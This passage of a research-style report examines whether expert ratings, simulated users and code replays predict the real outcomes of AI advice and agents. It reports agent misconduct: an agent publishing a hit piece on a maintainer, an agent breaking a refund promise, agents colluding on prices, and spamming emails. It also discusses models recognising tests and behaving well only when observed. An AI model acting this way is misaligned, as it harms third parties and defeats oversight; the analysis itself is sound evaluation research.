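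In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Developers who collected ratings after only one conversation would therefore have overestimated how much people would like the warm versions after a month. In a five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, 992 people asked an AI for relationship advice. How competent and useful the AI seemed, and how close people felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on whether the model had personal information about them.

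The warm versions slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to emotional health after a month. The estimated difference between the warm and cold versions was zero, with a confidence interval from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better. They also found no clear difference in social health. People who used the warm versions became more attached and felt sadder when conversations ended. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less.

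This result is much firmer than the one from Kenya, even though it included fewer people. Every participant has a well-being score, so each one helps show whether there was a small change. Only about 2% of the Kenyan patients had a treatment failure, which left the researchers little to compare.

The wording of the rating question also mattered. Participants found the warm versions more likeable but no more helpful, and warmth brought no benefit. People who discussed their emotions liked the AI slightly more than people who discussed British politics, but they rated it 4 points less helpful, and their emotional health was slightly worse at the end of the month. In both comparisons, the outcomes agreed with the helpfulness ratings and not with the likeability ratings. Two comparisons from one trial are not enough to establish that helpfulness is a good proxy for outcomes, but they give developers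 some reason to ask about helpfulness rather than likeability.

Four weeks may still be too short. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion app Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey, and the researchers' statistical correction for the missing people depends on assumptions that are hard to check. Participants also chose for themselves whether to use the app, so lonely people may use companions more and also see their friends less for reasons unrelated to the app.

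### Prices and households

Financial advice seems easier to check, because share prices are public. If a chatbot recommends a share today, anyone can save the recommendation and look up the price in a year. The user doesn't have to report anything, and the developer doesn't need to know whether the user bought the share. The check has to use new recommendations, because if a model is asked what to buy in 2020, its training data may include later prices.

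Prices are easy to observe, but they are a noisy measure of good advice. Suppose a model's recommended portfolio really does beat the market by 2 percentage points a year on average, and the yearly gap has a standard deviation of 10 points. After *n* years, the average gap has a standard error of 10/√n. For the true advantage to be two standard errors above zero,

2 = 2 × 10/√n, so n = 100 years

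Testing many recommendations at once helps, but less than it might seem, because shares tend to rise and fall together. If a chatbot recommended technology shares to a million people before a boom, they might all be happy with the advice, but the chatbot would have made only one lucky bet.

A household's losses are much harder to see. A researcher would need to know what the family bought, how much it paid and when it sold, which is mostly in private accounts. The researcher would also need to know what the family would have done without the advice, which isn't recorded anywhere. Market data can even make harmful advice look successful. For example, a family might put its £3,000 of emergency savings into a fund on a chatbot's advice and gain 5%, or £150, in a year. If the boiler breaks during that year and the family borrows £3,000 at 25% to replace it, the interest costs £750, leaving the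 family £600 worse off overall.

Some losses never become visible to the household. If £10,000 grows at 5% a year for 30 years, it becomes about £43,200, or about £37,500 if annual fees are half a percentage point higher. The household has lost about £5,700, but it sees that its savings have more than tripled and has no reason to complain. A reviewer who knows the available funds can calculate this loss from the transcript without waiting 30 years. However, the reviewer can't calculate how many people will buy the expensive fund and keep it.

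Consumer research on AI advice about money often either rates the answers or relies on what users remember. In *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, the British consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions to six AI tools, on subjects that included personal finance, and assessed the answers. It concluded that some advice "could prove costly if followed". These ratings do not show how many people follow the advice or how much they lose.

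Uswitch, a price-comparison company, surveyed British adults for *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026) and reports harms ranging from lost money to health scares. It also found that 18% had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without first checking it with anyone else. The five million figure could be too low or too high. People can report only the losses they notice, so the family with the expensive fund would not be counted, while someone who lost money in an ordinary market fall might blame the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues also saw financial losses among the consequences that users mentioned to Claude, but those reports have the same limitation.

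### Ratings and the outcomes behind them

Few of these ratings have a follow-up precise enough to support a firm verdict:

| Rating | Outcome that researchers compared it with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' ratings of diagnoses and treatment plans | Treatment failure within 14 days | Ratings rose, effect on patients uncertain |
| Users' approval of conversations with Claude | Signs of harm in the same conversation | Low after regretted actions, high after false beliefs |
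| How convincing and trustworthy an adviser seems | Donations of real money | Much higher ratings, no clear change in donations |
| How engaging and likeable a companion is | Emotional and social health after four weeks | Higher ratings, no detectable benefit |
| How helpful a companion is | Emotional and social health after four weeks | Similar ratings, similar health |
| Which?'s assessment of consumer advice | None | Unknown |

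In the first four comparisons, none of the higher-rated advice was shown to improve people's outcomes. These results give little support for using ratings in place of follow-up. The reasons differ, however, and only the companionship trial measured outcomes precisely enough to rule out even a small benefit to emotional health. Ratings can still catch plainly dangerous answers, though these comparisons weren't designed to test that. But a developer who reports that experts or users prefer a new model's advice has not shown that the advice is safer.

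## Whether simulated people respond as real people do

Ratings are a weak guide to outcomes, and one alternative is to simulate the outcomes. Most consequences of advice depend on what a person chooses to tell the chatbot, believe and do, so a simulation has to get those choices right. Hindsight simulation, for example, relies on a language model to play the shopper who decides whether to buy. A simulator could contain everything doctors know about bromide and still get the bromide case wrong if the simulated man asks whether the chemical is safe to eat but never eats it.

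### Ten medical scenarios

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well 1,298 people in the UK assessed medical scenarios with and without a language model's help. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each participant played the patient, chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet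 search or their own knowledge. A choice of care was correct if it matched the three doctors' answer, and a list was correct if it included at least one condition that four other doctors considered relevant.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and they reran the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
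|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people who used the models chose care no better than the control group and were worse at naming conditions.

In the conversations with people, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, mainly because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person added more symptoms later. Even when a model suggested a correct condition, people often failed to pick it out. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and only about a third were correct. The participants' final lists were hardly more accurate than the models' suggestions.

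Small differences in wording could also change the advice substantially. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues ran 300 conversations between models and simulated patients, ten for each combination of model and scenario. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never, whereas real people were split. The simulated scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than another, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher on average for the choice of care. For naming conditions, they scored the same or slightly lower.

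Each of those last figures comes from only ten scenarios, so they are imprecise, and a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. But a developer who relied on the simulation would have overestimated the models and had little idea where to look for the problem.

The instructions to the simulated patients may explain part of the gap. GPT-4o was told that it had no medical knowledge, should use simple words and must not invent symptoms. These instructions probably don't remove what a model learned in training about which symptoms matter. A model trained on thousands of case reports will tend to mention that a headache came on suddenly, a detail that a frightened student may leave out by saying only "my head really hurts".

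The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer ones might ask better questions or give clearer explanations. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users will benefit. No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with people and current models. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (August 2026) still relies on Bean and colleagues for evidence on how patients use chatbots. CARE-Bench reports that a newer product, ChatGPT Health, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies. However, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used written case descriptions, so it doesn't show what a person would have told the chatbot or done with its answer.

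The participants weren't ill either, and they chose an answer on a form. The experiment was still a simulation in which only the person was real, but replacing a simulated person with a real one was enough to cut the share of correctly named conditions by almost half.

### Customers who are too easy to serve

Customer service allows a closer comparison, because τ-bench gives simulated and human customers the same tasks. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in the benchmark's 165 airline and shop tasks, then compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, always GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of tasks with people and as many as 77.8% with a simulated customer. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people, an effect Zhou and colleagues call "easy mode".

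In the transcripts, simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number in the first message, while a real customer might just ask for help with a return. People wrote short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15% of messages, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. When something went wrong, people complained, while simulators were more likely to suggest another approach, which made the agent's job easier.

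More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Zhou and colleagues combined all their comparisons into a score from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. In a small trial on 50 tasks, a prompt telling GPT-5-mini about the faults they had found made it more humanlike in some respects, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

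If simulators always made agents look better by the same amount, a developer could subtract it. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the error changes direction. They chose 18 of the shop tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, defined by how often GPT-4o succeeded with a simulated customer (0%, 20%, 40% and so on up to 100%). People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then tried the same tasks with the same agent. To measure the mismatch, the researchers used

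calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ is the success rate with people at difficulty level *i*, sᵢ is the rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of the human attempts made at that level. For US participants the error was 15.1 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it managed only 39.0% with people.

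The result for the hardest tasks may partly reflect how the researchers selected them. They based each difficulty level on five simulated runs, and a task with a true success rate of 10% will fail all five 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out and make a poor simulator look good. At the individual levels, the simulation was wrong by 11.7 points on average. But the six levels average 50% by construction, and Americans who spoke Standard American English had an average success rate of 50.6%, so a developer who compared only the averages would have thought the simulation almost perfect.

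The simulation was a worse guide for some groups than for others. Speakers of African American Vernacular English had a success rate of 39.4% and a calibration error of 20.3 points. Among those aged 55 and over, the success rate was 33.4%, compared with 52.1% for speakers of Standard American English of the same age, though this group had only 22 people. Calibration errors for young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 15.6 and 18.9 points. A bank that tested its agent only on simulated customers could easily miss that the agent was serving some real customers badly.

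A developer who relies on simulated customers could also try to fix the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones. They attributed 48.9% of the simulated failures to the agent alone, but only 24.5% of the failures with people. Most of the failures with people happened because the customer misunderstood something or left out part of the request. An agent might prevent such mistakes by, for example, repeating the whole order back to the customer, but a developer who had read only the simulated transcripts would have less reason to add that step.

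Both studies recruited people to act out a customer's instructions, so the "real" customers had no refund at stake. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) avoids this problem by starting from 1,000 real chatbot conversations in 16 domains and giving simulated users the same tasks. It also concludes that tests with simulated users may overstate how well chatbots perform.

### People who are all alike

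Harm often involves unusual people, and simulated people vary too little to represent them. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 models answer psychiatric questionnaires as simulated patients and compared them with real respondents who had the same total score. The simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less. On most questionnaires they reported nearly every symptom at a middling level, whereas a real person might sleep terribly but have a normal appetite. Larger models, extra reasoning and more detailed patient descriptions did not eliminate the difference.

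A small loss of variety among simulated people can have a large effect on how often they show rare behaviour. Suppose that readiness to act on a strange suggestion follows a bell curve, and that only people at least two standard deviations above the average act on it, which is about 2.3% of people. If simulated people have the same average but a standard deviation two thirds as large, the threshold is three standard deviations above their average, and only 0.13% reach it. The simulator would underestimate how often people act on the suggestion by a factor of about 17, despite getting the average right.

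The man in the bromide case was surely in the tail of such a curve, because most people who read that bromide can replace chloride do not buy some and use it as table salt for three months.

A developer can ask for unusual simulated users, but someone must then decide how unusual to make them and how many to include. *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of how chatbots treat users with mental health problems, relies on simulated users and acknowledges that they are hard to check because it is unclear what a realistic conversation should look like. Clinicians are most familiar with therapy sessions, but people tend to be much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist.

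### What simulated users do well

Simulated users can show that a flaw exists even if they don't behave like typical real users. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three health chatbots that people in India, South Africa and Kenya use on WhatsApp. The chatbots recognised emergencies at first, but withdrew their emergency advice when the simulated user played the symptoms down without adding any new medical information. One chatbot agreed that a mother could wait until morning to take her child to a clinic, although the child had an ear infection and had developed a bad headache and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of meningitis.

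This is a real fault whether or not many mothers talk that way, and the developers could fix it before a child was harmed. The lead authors work for UserTrace, the company behind the test, but the examples are convincing by themselves. Simulated users are too cooperative by default, so Mittal and colleagues had to tell them to push back, and knew what to tell them because local experts had studied samples of real conversations. The test can't show how often real users push back, or how many of them would have stayed at home, so it can't be used to work out the number of harms.

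Simulators may also be good enough for choosing between two agents, since this only requires the better agent to score higher. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) proposes judging simulators partly by whether they rank agents in the same order as a trusted reference. This standard seems sensible for task success, but it could fail for safety if people find one agent much more persuasive than the other while simulated users follow both equally readily.

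On some measures, simulated users are already close to people. Zhou and colleagues calculated the same kind of calibration error as Seshadri and colleagues, and found an error of 9.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 8.1 for one group of human participants compared with another. So if a developer only wants to know roughly how often an agent will complete tasks of a given difficulty, some simulators may be nearly as good as a new group of people. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated users with 146 people who planned trips, meals, gifts and courses of study. GPT-4o rated the two groups' conversations about equally useful, although people tended to work step by step and simulated users more often asked for a whole plan at once.

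Training a model to imitate users can help. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that assistants performed much worse with some simulators trained on real conversations than with cooperative simulators, which revealed hidden weaknesses in the assistants. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) tested simulators on 909 conversations in which people had rated an assistant's help with mathematics or writing. The trained simulators' ratings matched the human ratings better than those of models given only instructions. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, however, the four specialised simulators did not close the gap, and they probably lowered the agent's success rate because they were bad at following the task.

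More convincing simulated people are not necessarily better at predicting how real people respond. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), two psychology experts interviewed simulated psychiatric patients. The experts' first diagnosis was the intended one in 29 of 30 interviews when the patients had structured profiles, and in 24 of 30 when the model playing the patient received only the raw case. Such patients are useful for testing whether a chatbot can diagnose a textbook case, but these results don't show whether a real patient with the same illness would take the chatbot's advice. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trained models to write messages that are hard to tell from a particular user's own, and it still calls user simulation "a difficult task overall".

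The best evidence that simulated people respond as real people do comes from social science. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on Americans, which typically tested whether reading a message changed people's opinions. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85. It was no lower for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4 was trained, so the model had not simply memorised the answers.

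This result is remarkable, but it concerns the average response to a fixed text. GPT-4 also tended to predict effects that were too large, an error that does not by itself lower a correlation. Predicting harm from a chatbot means predicting what an unusual person will do, perhaps weeks after a conversation they helped to steer. The trial in which 75% of people reported following GPT-4o's advice would be a good test. Researchers could let simulated participants talk to the same model and check whether they follow its advice at the same rate, and for the same kinds of recommendation.

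### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs, a company that tests autonomous agents, has run both a simulated shop and a real one. In its Vending-Bench (2025), an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for months of simulated time. It orders stock by email from suppliers played by a language model, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. An equation simulates the customers by calculating each day's sales from factors such as the prices, the range of products, the day of the week and the weather. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results varied a lot, and in one bad run it tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. It finished with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for a human who tried the task once.

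In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs then let a related model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money. Its customers could write to the agent, and they did things that the equation could not. One asked for a tungsten cube, others joined in, and the agent began to stock metal cubes and sold them at a loss. Employees also talked it into giving them discount codes and free products. When one employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense because they were nearly all of the customers, the agent agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

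A better simulation might have caught some of its mistakes, which had nothing to do with awkward customers. It set prices without checking its costs, and for a while told people to pay into an account that did not exist. The two experiments also used different models and tools, so the difference in profit can't be attributed to real customers alone. But a large part of the losses came from customers haggling, joking and asking for favours, which Vending-Bench's customers could not do.

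In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase in which newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money. That month the Wall Street Journal reported that journalists in its newsroom had persuaded the agent running a similar machine to give away almost everything, including a PlayStation, partly by showing it forged company documents. The journalists were trying to break it, but a shop open to the public will get some customers like that.

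Andon Labs applied lessons from its real vending machines to Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which suppliers may try to cheat the agent and unhappy customers may demand refunds. Simulation can therefore reproduce what people do once someone has seen them do it. A more imaginative designer could have included requests for discounts from the start, without running a real shop, but customers' interest in tungsten cubes would have been harder to guess.

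### People outside the conversation

Third parties, who are affected by an agent without talking to it, are the hardest people to simulate. A developer can compare a simulated customer's messages with a real customer's, but third parties may not appear in the transcript at all unless the test's designer thought to include them. They also haven't agreed to take part, and if they are harmed, they may not know that an AI was involved or whom to tell.

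Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, described such a case in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). In February 2026, an autonomous agent submitted a change to the software. Shambaugh rejected it because the project wanted contributions from humans. The agent then looked into his work and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. He didn't know who was running the agent. The operator later came forward anonymously and denied telling it to attack him.

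A reviewer who read the agent's transcript could have condemned the post without knowing how it affected Shambaugh. But a test could have produced such a transcript only if its designer had included a simulated maintainer who said no and had given the agent a blog. Shambaugh was also unusually well placed to respond, because he understood the technology and had readers of his own. A plumber whom an agent had accused of overcharging might notice only that customers had stopped calling.

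Conduct can also look harmless until the other person reacts. In the AI Village, an experiment run by the non-profit Sage, agents use real computers with internet access. In December 2025, the agents were told to perform acts of kindness, and one based on Claude Opus 4.5 sent a thank-you email to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Pike was furious and said so publicly. In the preceding weeks, agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and journalists, most of which contained errors. A language model judging his thank-you email might well have called it considerate, and a simulated Pike, if he was as polite as most simulated users, would have replied with thanks.

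The harm in this case was small, and Sage told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. One such message is a minor annoyance. But if a million people each had an agent that sent 300, everyone with an inbox would be affected, and no single transcript would show the combined harm.

Simulated markets can show some of these combined effects. In Microsoft Research's Magentic Marketplace (2025), some agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses such as restaurants. The shopping agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so a fast reply gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that a better product did. In a real market, a good restaurant with a slow agent could lose most of its customers and never learn why. The bias comes from the agents, so the simulation is decent evidence that it exists. The damage it would do depends on how people respond, for example whether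 disappointed customers switch the agent off.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. They arrived at prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. The harm would fall on shoppers, who have no contact with the agents and see only a price. An equation may be a reasonable substitute for these shoppers, because economists have a lot of data on how sales respond to prices. If 10,000 people each pay 50 cents more a week, their combined loss is $5,000 a week, which can be calculated without simulating their conversations. But the equation doesn't show who goes without, because sales figures don't distinguish a family that stops buying fresh fruit because of the price from one that prefers biscuits.

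### Harmless tests of harmful effects

A test of an untrusted agent must not hurt anyone, but the effects that matter most for safety are harms. So the developer has to prevent the agent from doing damage or replace the people it could hurt with simulated ones. Either way, nobody outside the test can react to what the agent does.

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) announced that frontier training now runs without live internet access. This is a sensible precaution that would prevent a model in training from sending a stranger an insulting email, but it also means that the model will not interact with real strangers until that training is over.

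Making a test harmless also gives the model a way to recognise it. A capable agent could check whether the people answering its emails exist elsewhere on the internet, or whether the money it spends runs out. Developers can hide many such clues, and OpenAI's tool simulator produced sessions that a judge could not tell from real ones. But a model could hold off misbehaving until after release without recognising every test. It could behave well whenever it might be in a test, and misbehave only in a situation too dangerous for testers to create, such as having control of a real power station. Harmless tests can't rule this out directly, however many there are or however realistic, because they can't include that situation.

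When a model misbehaves in simulation, the behaviour is hard to interpret because there is no real victim. In a later run of Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. The model may have broken its promise as a move in a business game, much as an honest person bluffs at poker. The run doesn't show whether it would treat a real customer better.

Developers can partly avoid the dilemma by letting agents do small amounts of harm to people who have agreed to it. Anthropic's staff knew that an AI was running their shop, and the worst likely result was a bad deal on an item such as a metal cube. Volunteers could also stand in for third parties, for example by agreeing to receive an agent's emails among their ordinary ones for a month, without knowing which were which, and then reporting how much time they had lost. But volunteers may be more patient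 than Pike was, and they can't consent on other people's behalf to harms such as a citywide power failure.

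## Whether later software failures can be found by running projects forward

Software is a better subject for simulation than people, because a developer can run a program instead of guessing how it will respond. Open-source projects also keep a record of every past change, often with thousands of automatic tests. A researcher can take a project from a year ago, let an AI agent change it, and then replay the following year's work on top of that change. This comes close to meeting the conditions for trusting a simulated consequence, because the code fixes the rules and the saved project is a complete starting state. If the replay misses some of what really happened, a simulation of patients or borrowers will probably miss more.

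### From passing tests to an accepted change

A coding agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change to a project. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it into the main code. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives the agent a real problem from a project's past and counts the attempt as a success if the automatic tests pass, without a maintainer's review.

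In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a study in which four active maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged, and they were not told which changes came from people and which from AI models.

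The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though all of them were already part of the project. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some objections were about style, which matters little for safety, but others were that the change broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem.

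Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a rejected change, so METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of better work. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

Newer benchmarks are designed to include the maintainer's judgement in the score. The coding company Cognition launched one in June 2026 with Lu, Pan and colleagues' *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026). It is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge the agent's change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's written criteria, which cover the project's conventions as well as correct behaviour. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and stricter criteria. At its launch in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Gemini 4 Argon 26.3%. Anthropic's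 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

A change that fails an essential criterion scores 0, and any other change gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets, so these scores aren't the share of changes a maintainer would merge. More importantly, a maintainer's approval is another expert rating, given before anyone has relied on the code, so finding out how the code turned out requires following it after the merge.

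### Following merged code for a year

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. For every line that an agent or a person added, they checked whether a later commit (a saved set of changes) altered or deleted it. They then classified each of those commits by purpose, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature.

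Simple percentages would mislead here, because some lines joined the project a year before the end of the study and others only a week before. A survival curve deals with this by estimating the share of lines still unchanged at each age, using only the lines that have been around long enough. Suppose an agent adds ten lines. One changes on day 30, so 9/10 survive. Four others are so new that the study ends before they reach day 90. Of the remaining five, one changes on day 90, so 4/5 of those survive. The estimated survival after 90 days is

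9/10 × 4/5 = 72%

Someone who just counted two changed lines out of ten would have put it at 80%.

The hazard is the rate at which lines that are still unchanged get changed, and the hazard ratio divides the agent's rate by the human rate:

hazard ratio = agent hazard / human hazard

If 2% of the surviving human-written lines and 3% of the surviving agent-written lines change each month, the hazard ratio is 1.5. After a year, 1 − 0.98¹² = 21.5% of the human lines and 1 − 0.97¹² = 30.6% of the agent lines have changed. A hazard ratio only compares two rates, so it doesn't show whether changes are common or rare.

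In Xia and Miller's data, the hazard ratio for changes of any kind was 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), so agents' code may change no more often than people's. But its rate of corrective changes (bug fixes, security fixes and reversals) was about 46% higher, with an interval from 2% to 108%. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. That difference of 13 lines per thousand is small for a hobby project but could matter a great deal in a hospital's software.

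Agents also introduced more security weaknesses. An automatic scanner raised 1.14 times as many security warnings per line of agent code as per line of human code, and 1.51 times as many serious ones. Known vulnerabilities in outside software the code depended on were 1.10 times as common. But the scanner checked the code as it stood at the merge, so a developer could have had these warnings on the first day without tracking what happened later. The warnings also aren't attacks, since some are false alarms and others concern weaknesses that nobody will ever exploit.

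For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests that a project merged without review, agent code changed about 6% faster relative to human code. At that rate, a project that reviewed nothing would have a hazard ratio 1.75 times that of a project that reviewed everything. This is weak evidence that review itself lowers the ratio, because the interval for the 1.75 figure starts at 1.01 and projects that review less may differ in other ways.

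The human baseline is also uncertain because people paste in AI-written code without labelling it, and that code counts as human in the comparison. This probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

### When the method decides the answer

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested how far such findings depend on the researchers' choices. They analysed 854,139 lines from 2,802 pull requests in 215 projects in 88 defensible ways, for example by counting each line once or each pull request once.

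Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. The choices made in the analysis changed the size of this difference but hardly ever its direction. For Devin, an agent that developers leave to complete whole tasks, the result depended on the method. Across all projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code changed sooner than human code when they treated every line as independent. Only 3 of the 22 did after allowing for the fact that lines in the same project tend to change or survive together, and randomly shuffling the labels "agent" and "human" produced as many such findings. When Rahman and colleagues compared Devin only with people working on the same projects, no analysis found a difference.

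Lines cluster in projects much as patients clustered by clinical officer in the Kenyan trial, because one commit can rewrite a whole file. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If each project contributes *m* lines and the correlation between lines in the same project is ρ, then *n* lines carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 100,000 lines from 100 projects and a correlation of 0.1, that is 100,000 / 100.9, or about 990. An analysis that ignores the correlation will be far too confident.

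The choice of which files to count also affects the result. Projects often contain copies of other people's software, which a developer replaces all at once when a new version comes out. In this data, such copies and automatically generated files made up 34% of the human lines and under 4% of the agent lines. Including them raised the share of human lines that later changed from 30.1% to 50.3%, which made agents' code look more durable by comparison.

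In an earlier study, Rahman and colleagues sorted commits by searching their descriptions for keywords, including "auth", which was meant to catch work on authentication. If the program also searched inside longer words, it would have matched "Co-authored-by", a phrase that agents add to their commits. With this method, 29.7% of changes to agent code counted as preventive maintenance, compared with 18.8% for human code.

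This matters for Xia and Miller's finding about corrective work, which depends on knowing which commits fix bugs. They labeled commits with keyword rules, using a language model for ambiguous cases, and the labels agreed very well with one researcher's reading of 100 commits. But when Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data, the result for corrective work depended on which classifier they used. The finding of no clear overall difference held up.

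So we can observe a real outcome without knowing what it means. The CAST investigators could count deaths, which are clearly bad, but a changed line of code might be a corrected mistake, a new feature or a tidier layout. An unchanged line might be excellent, or it might belong to a part of the program that nobody uses or dares to alter.

Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues that used a narrower outcome, counting only follow-up changes the researchers had verified as fixes. Over 30 days, the odds of needing such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's. Together with Xia and Miller's result, this makes it more likely than not that agents' code needed more repair than people's, though the size of the difference is very uncertain.

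### Replaying a project's future

A replay can produce a record of this kind without waiting a year. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 pairs of earlier and later versions of real Python projects, separated by an average of 233 days and 71 commits. The agent starts from the earlier version and has up to 20 rounds to make it pass the later version's tests. In each round, a model acting as the architect studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a model acting as the programmer changes the code to meet them. Each later round starts from the code produced in the previous one.

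The score gives later rounds more weight:

score = Σ γⁱ aᵢ / Σ γⁱ

Here aᵢ is the progress after round *i*, from 0 for none to 1 for passing every target test, and it is negative if the code has become worse than at the start. The weight γ is at least 1. An agent whose progress over three rounds is 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 has the same average, 0.5, as one with 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With γ = 2, the declining agent scores 0.46 and the improving one 0.59.

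The result most relevant to safety is how often an agent broke something that used to work, which programmers call a regression. Most of the 20 models caused at least one regression in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided regressions entirely in more than half.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes agents build on their own earlier code, whereas in SWE-CI they start from a human design. The benchmark has 36 handwritten problems, divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent writes a program that searches Python files, then extends it to JavaScript and C++, then adds more complex kinds of search, and finally adds three more languages. An agent that designed the first stage only for Python has a lot to rewrite. At each stage the agent knows what the program must do but not what later stages will require, and it never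 sees the tests.

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. This standard is strict because one early mistake can make every later stage fail. Excluding the tests carried over from earlier stages, its score was 28.1%.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how much of a program's complexity was in functions that were already complicated. This share rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 human projects. Telling the agents to avoid bloated code made the code cleaner at first but didn't stop it from getting worse. But complexity is only a proxy for later problems, and results from two other benchmarks cast doubt on that proxy.

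### Running the same task from two starting points

A low score late in a replay doesn't show that the agent's earlier code caused it, since the later task may just be harder. To separate these two causes, researchers have run the same later task once starting from human code and once starting from agent code.

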